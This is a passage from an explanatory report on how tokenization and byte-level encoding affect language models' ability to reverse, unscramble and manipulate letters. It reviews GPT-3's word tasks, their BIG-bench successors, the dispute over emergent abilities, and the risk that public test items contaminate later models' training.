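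They compared this model with ordinary T5, with versions that had separate letters in the input, the output or both, and with ByT5, a Google model that reads bytes. The table gives percentage accuracy for tokens that did and did not appear in the task's training examples.

| Model | Reversal, familiar tokens | Reversal, new tokens | Unscrambling, familiar tokens | Unscrambling, new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
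| Ordinary T5 | 49.3 | 0.3 | 97.8 | 2.9 |
| T5 with intervention training | 59.7 | 28.0 | 99.0 | 72.6 |
| T5, letters in output only | 99.2 | 5.7 | 92.3 | 3.7 |
| T5, letters in input only | 53.4 | 17.9 | 99.5 | 73.0 |
| T5, letters in both | 99.8 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 71.2 |
| ByT5 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 74.7 |

Most rows in the table use the same starting model and differ only in how it receives or writes the text, so they are strong evidence that encoding matters. With new tokens, ordinary T5 almost never reverses a string, but it nearly always succeeds when both the input and the output are split into separate letters. Unscrambling needs separate letters only in the input, since the model can write the answer as a familiar word.

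The gains from intervention training on new tokens need careful interpretation because Huang and colleagues built each new token's representation from average representations of its letters, which in effect gave the model the spelling. The model then solved most of the unscrambling items but only 28% of the reversals.

Adding spelling information to a model's input doesn't always help it reverse words. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, combined each token's embedding with information about its first 16 bytes and their order. They trained models with and without this addition on the same data in the same order. At about 800 million parameters, the addition raised accuracy at counting a letter from 12.6% to 27.4%, and accuracy at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Both models scored 0% on reversing 100 words, and usually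 wrote the word forwards. Rabe and colleagues conclude that reversal requires a procedure as well as access to letters. However, their models still had to write the answer in ordinary tokens, which was a serious handicap in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

### Do longer tokens cause more errors?

Another approach is to leave the text unchanged and check whether a model makes more mistakes on words with certain kinds of tokens. Uzan and Pinter (2026) did this in *CHARBENCH* with 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, to count a given letter, count the different letters, or find the first or last position of a letter. The models had to answer with only a number, so they could not spell the word out first. Average accuracy was 77% for counting a letter, 44% for finding its first position, and 32% for finding its last.

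The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with accuracy at counting a letter (−0.05 on average). The word's length (−0.21) and the number of times the letter occurred (−0.31) mattered more. But GPT-4o was worse at finding a letter's first or last position when the letter was inside a longer token, with correlations of −0.25 for the first position and −0.26 for the last. No other measured property had a stronger link with GPT-4o's accuracy on these two tasks.

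The counting result fits poorly with a simple tokenizer explanation but does not refute it, because all seven models use BPE. The study compares words that are split differently, so it cannot show how the same models would do with separate letters. The results for position are more relevant to unscrambling, which depends on the order of letters. They also suggest that GPT-3's difficulty with reversed words may lie in the answer more than in the scrambled input. A string like "stcejbo" probably breaks into short pieces that are easy to spell, whereas the answer is a common word and often a single long token.

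Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether tokenization is crucial or barely matters. Uzan and Pinter argue that many of them are hard to interpret because they added separators to the text, which makes it longer and unlike the model's usual input. The same objection applies to the experiments with spaced-out anagrams.

### Models that read bytes

The most direct comparison is with models that have no subword tokens. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte-level and subword models of similar design, with 200 million to 3 billion parameters. They tested the models on CUTE, a benchmark that includes spelling words and inserting, deleting or swapping letters. The largest byte-level model scored 99.9% overall and the largest subword model 80.8%.

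The byte-level and subword models trained on roughly the same amount of text. Extra computation cannot explain the gap between them. The byte-level models used more at each size because their sequences were longer, but the smallest one scored 99.2%, well above the largest subword model, with about an eighth of the training computation of that larger model, estimated as parameters times tokens. The byte-level models also had two additions to their design and training that the subword models lacked.

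The subword model's own results are even more revealing. It did far better on random strings, which break into short tokens, than on real words:

| Task (3 billion parameters) | Subword, real words | Subword, random strings | Byte-level, real words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 81.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Inserting a letter | 31.5 | 95.1 | 99.8 |
| Deleting a letter | 41.1 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Substituting a letter | 32.0 | 94.8 | 100.0 |
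| Swapping letters | 18.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 |

The model could clearly swap letters, but it usually failed when they were hidden inside a familiar word. Length may explain some of the difference, since Wang and colleagues' example of a random string, "bdj", has only three letters.

Amharic may provide a natural version of this experiment. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) suggests that ordinary language models do unusually well on letter tasks in Amharic because their tokenizers typically have no merges for its script, so they split the text into bytes.

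Other comparisons show much smaller gains. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) tested a subword model with 7.5 billion parameters against AU-Net 2, which reads bytes but groups them into words inside the network. AU-Net 2 scored higher on spelling, 97.3% to 91.5%, but both models scored only about 2% on swapping letters. The grouping may partly explain the small gains, since *Toppling the Hierarchy* found that models that work on bytes throughout are best at letter tasks. Practice probably matters too, since Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on tasks like those in CUTE before the test. Their byte-level scores therefore show how well such models can learn to handle letters, not how they would perform after ordinary training.

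*One Byte, One Token* (2026) compares a 27-billion-parameter model before and after it was converted to process text as bytes. When neither version could reason before answering, the original scored between 6% and 23% on counting, locating and reversing Chinese characters, and the converted model scored between 25% and 37%. A common Chinese character takes three bytes, so even the converted model had to group bytes into characters before it could count or reverse them.

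## How later models do on these tasks and their descendants

The best-known results for later models come from tasks similar to GPT-3's word tasks, rather than from OpenAI's original files. Two of these tasks are in BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 language model tests released in 2022. Its cycled letters task uses the same rule as GPT-3's version, while its word unscrambling task shuffles every letter of the word.

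### The BIG-bench versions

In word unscrambling, the prompt is an unfinished sentence. One item in Hugging Face's *word unscrambling zero shot sampled* begins "The word nttyaiqu is a scrambled version of the English word", and the model has to add "quantity". This wording describes the distortion accurately, so a model given no examples doesn't have to guess the rule, whereas GPT-3 had to with reversed or cycled words.

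The items are harder than GPT-3's anagrams because no letter has to stay in place. "Quantity" has 8!/2! = 20,160 arrangements, but only 360 if the first and last letters are fixed, as in anagrams 1. The scoring is more forgiving in one respect, since an item can have up to four accepted answers. This presumably covers pairs such as "trial" and "trail". In GPT-3's files, only one word of such a pair counts as correct.

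BIG-bench's cycled letters task is closer to GPT-3's original. Google's list of BIG-bench tasks describes it as "Unscramble the letters into a word", which is almost the same as GPT-3's instruction, and neither mentions rotation. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives "remo" for "more" as an example of cycled letters and "nad" for "and" as an example of word unscrambling, so both tasks seem to include words shorter than GPT-3's five-letter minimum.

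### Unscrambling as an "emergent ability"

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made word unscrambling well known. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Accuracy on such a task stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply.

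Wei and colleagues report that accuracy on word unscrambling, with two examples in the prompt, rose sharply at about the same model scale as accuracy on a BIG-bench arithmetic test. On the arithmetic test, the rise came at 13 billion parameters for the GPT-3 models and at 68 billion for LaMDA, a family of Google models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that such jumps come mostly from the scoring. Suppose a model's chance of getting one token right rises smoothly with its size. If an answer has several tokens and earns credit only when all are right, the chance of credit is roughly the single-token chance raised to the power of the number of tokens.

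If each token were a single letter, a model that got each letter of a ten-letter word right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole word right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 98% per letter, it would get about 82% of words right. Raising per-letter accuracy by 8 points would therefore raise whole-word accuracy by 47 points, although the average number of wrong letters would fall only from 1 to 0.2.

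At 50% accuracy per letter, the model would get about one word in a thousand right, so it would probably score zero on a test with a few hundred items. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also blame small test sets for making weak models look as if they can't do a task at all.

Their evidence fits this account well. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers identified in BIG-bench appeared under two measures, exact match and an all-or-nothing score for multiple-choice questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' multiplication and addition by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth curves. They did not rescore word unscrambling this way.

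### Whether scoring explains GPT-3's jump

The table applies the same arithmetic in reverse to GPT-3's random insertion scores. It shows the accuracy per letter that would produce each score if every word had ten letters and errors were independent.

| Parameters | Whole words right (%) | Implied accuracy per letter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.11 | 51 |
| 350 million | 0.28 | 56 |
| 760 million | 2.19 | 68 |
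| 1.3 billion | 4.18 | 73 |
| 2.7 billion | 6.61 | 76 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.0 | 80 |
| 13 billion | 27.3 | 88 |
| 175 billion | 67.2 | 96 |

The jump largely disappears, with the last two steps adding 8 points each and the earlier ones 3 to 12. The final step also covers a 13-fold increase in model size, while every earlier increase is less than threefold. A few models between 13 and 175 billion parameters would have made even the original curve look less abrupt. The test sets have 10,000 items, enough to measure a score of 0.11%, so their size is not a factor.

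So the scoring could explain the jump, but we don't know that it did. GPT-3 usually writes a common word as one or two tokens, so errors have few chances to compound in the answer. They would have to build up as the model processes the separated letters in the question, and we can't tell from whole-word scores whether that happens.

Cycled letters has the same answers and scoring as random insertion, but its scores rise gradually. The same calculation gives a per-letter accuracy of 74% for the smallest model and 91% for the largest. Regardless of how the scoring affected the shape of the curves, GPT-3 models improved faster at random insertion than at cycled letters.

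### Partial credit for a scrambled word

Wei and colleagues had already looked for hidden progress on word unscrambling by measuring LaMDA's cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model assigns more probability to the correct answer. In models of up to 27 billion parameters, the loss fell while the error rate stayed near 100%. This supports the view that exact match misses gradual progress. But the loss curve bends at the size where exact match starts to rise, so some of the acceleration may be real.

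They considered exact match the only sensible score for this task, because the usual partial-credit measures compare whole words. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tried an alternative, token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. Exact-match scores again jumped. Edit distance improved steadily among the smaller models and then leveled off, unlike the smooth improvement Schaeffer and colleagues found in arithmetic.

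The paper argues that edit distance is a poor measure because it barely separates easy items from hard ones and correlates only weakly with exact match. This is plausible, since answers of one or two tokens leave little room for partial credit, and the early gains may only reflect small models learning to reply with a single short word. The paper's substitute, which uses a text-encoding model to measure the similarity between the model's answer and the correct one, also correlated poorly with exact match.

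The wider dispute over whether abilities emerge suddenly has continued. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports abrupt improvement on two multiple-choice exams even with continuous measures, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the question as contested. For word unscrambling, the loss results are the best evidence available, and they suggest that exact match exaggerates a change that had already begun in smaller models.

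### GPT-4 and scrambled sentences

By 2023, GPT-4 could read text in which every word was scrambled. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) gave it and other models scrambled news sentences, such as one beginning "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs" ("Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters"), and asked for the originals. The 418 items were published between March and August 2023, so the models were unlikely to have memorized them.

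They scrambled the words in three ways: any letter could move, the first letter stayed in place, or the first and last letters both stayed in place, as in anagrams 1. They mainly measured the percentage by which a model reduced the edit distance to the original sentence, meaning the number of single-character changes needed to recover it. GPT-4 reduced it by more than 95% under all three methods. The other models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were not far behind when the first and last letters stayed in place, but did much worse when any letter could move.

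To test whether this skill carried over to other tasks, Cao and colleagues also scrambled the questions in a set of math word problems. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. Scrambling breaks familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, so GPT-4's results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the tokenizer explanation.

These results are not comparable with GPT-3's 15.1% on anagrams 1. Removing 95% of the edit distance does not mean restoring 95% of the words, and many words in a sentence are short and easy to unscramble, such as "het" or "no". Context also helps a lot, since a model that has worked out "won the 2023 Masters" can guess "Tournament" from very few letters. Cao and colleagues describe BIG-bench's task, which uses single words without context, as closer to a wordplay puzzle.

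It is unclear why GPT-4 did so much better than the others. Cao and colleagues suggest that its training may have included text with many errors or exercises in repairing damaged text, or that the ability came with scale. They could not test either idea because OpenAI had released so little information about the model.

### Llama 3 and longer words

Chai and colleagues tested five models on single words in both BIG-bench tasks and scored the answers by exact match. The models were Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, two Mistral models, and GPT-4 Turbo. The larger Llama model beat the smaller one, and GPT-4 Turbo beat all the others.

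Chai and colleagues also sorted the word unscrambling items by length and gave the Llama models one example each. Both models did best on short words and struggled with words of 12 to 18 letters, where the larger model kept only a moderate lead. They attribute this to tokenization, but longer words also have far more arrangements and are usually rarer, which would have the same effect. Even if accuracy per letter stayed at 90%, a model would get 59% of five-letter words right and only 23% of 14-letter words.

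Adding examples to the prompt did not reliably help. This seems to contradict GPT-3's results, but the BIG-bench prompt for word unscrambling already states the task, and Chai and colleagues tried only a few examples, whereas OpenAI used 100. We would expect this result if the models had already learned how to solve anagrams and needed little help recognizing them. The result for cycled letters is harder to explain this way, because an example shows that the letters have kept their order, which greatly narrows the search.

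### Why probable answers matter

A model can also get a word right without working out all its letters. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that a system trained to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

One of their tests used rot-13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places away in the alphabet. Each encoded sentence has exactly one correct decoding. GPT-4 decoded 51% of sentences correctly when the answer was probable text and 13% when it was improbable. When asked to reverse the order of a list of words, it got 97% right if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not.

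McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences, replaced one word in each with a similar but unlikely one, and encoded the results. When GPT-4 decoded them, it often restored the original word, writing "own" where the text had "owl" and "others" where it had "otters". It seems to have combined incomplete information about the letters with a strong bias toward likely sentences.

All the answers in GPT-3's five tasks are common words, so guessing a common word from partial information always works in the model's favor. If a model can make out "succ" and "ion" in a random-insertion item, "succession" is an easy guess. The same fragments would help much less with a rare surname or a made-up word. High scores on these tasks therefore show that a model can recover common words, which may require less skill with letters than it appears to.

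McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of whole sentences, so the size of the effect could differ for single words. Using rare words or nonsense strings as answers would be a simple way to measure it for random insertion, cycled letters and reversed words. Nonsense strings wouldn't work for the anagram tasks, because only a real word counts as a correct answer.

Another good test would be to have models spell ordinary words backwards. GPT-3 had to turn "stcejbo" into "objects", a common word. Turning "objects" into "stcejbo" requires the same operation but has an improbable answer. GPT-3 nearly always failed to recover the common word, which should have been the easier direction for a next-word predictor.

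How common a task is also affects performance. GPT-4 formed a word from the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. The two operations are about equally complex, but people often make acronyms from first letters. This supports using an invented distortion to test whether a model can learn a rule from examples.

### Recent models and written reasoning

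GPT-4 and Llama 3 are now old models, so their errors are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Researchers still use the BIG-bench task. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) included word unscrambling among 38 tasks for 12 models, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They listed it under "known failures" but put it in their standard set, not the harder set they built from tests on which models "genuinely struggle".

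The study tested whether models can tell when they have made a mistake. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, effort and several other qualities from 1 to 10. Across five tasks that included word unscrambling, reported effort separated right answers from wrong ones better (0.73) than confidence did (0.66), on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures pool all the models and all five tasks, so they don't show how well the best models unscramble words.

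Comparisons with GPT-3 are also difficult because many recent models reason in writing before they answer. They can list the letters of "stcejbo", copy them in reverse and check the result, much as Peter Welinder's long prompt made GPT-3 do. For an anagram, they can propose a word, compare the letters and try again. In the original tests, GPT-3 had to answer immediately. If a reasoning model restored all 10,000 reversed words, much of the improvement over GPT-3's 0.44% could come from the extra steps.

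A model that can run code has an even greater advantage. A single line of Python reverses a word or removes its punctuation, and a short program with a word list solves the other three tasks, except for items with more than one valid answer. A score is therefore useful only if it is published with details of whether the model could reason first, whether it had tools and how many examples it saw.

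### Public answers and fresh items

OpenAI's files, including the answers, have been public since 2020, and TensorFlow's copy is set up for supervised training. OpenAI's contamination check covered only GPT-3's training data, so it provides no evidence about contamination in later models.

A later model could have memorized some of the 50,000 pairs. The files are compressed, so an ordinary web crawl is less likely to have picked up their contents, but copies and sample items exist elsewhere. A high score on the original items is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it was in 2020, especially for a model whose developer has not published its training data.

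New items are easy to make for most of the tasks. Reshuffling the letters of a long word or inserting different symbols will almost certainly produce a new item. Cycling the letters gives only a few variants of each word, and reversing them gives just one, so new reversal items require other words. Choosing rarer words or nonsense strings would also make the answers harder to guess.

Even when the test items are new, the tasks themselves no longer are. Brown and colleagues could argue that GPT-3 had probably never seen them. Since then, the prompts and examples have appeared in their paper, in BIG-bench and in many discussions of what language models get wrong. Letter puzzles are also convenient for training, because a program can generate any number of them and check the answers. A current model may have been trained on all five distortions with other words, so even a perfect score on new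 items would not show that it had learned the rule from the prompt.

The original files are still useful for comparing models under GPT-3's conditions, with 100 examples and an immediate answer. They would be most informative for models with known training data, such as two models that differ only in their tokenizers, because a researcher could search that data for the test items and similar puzzles.
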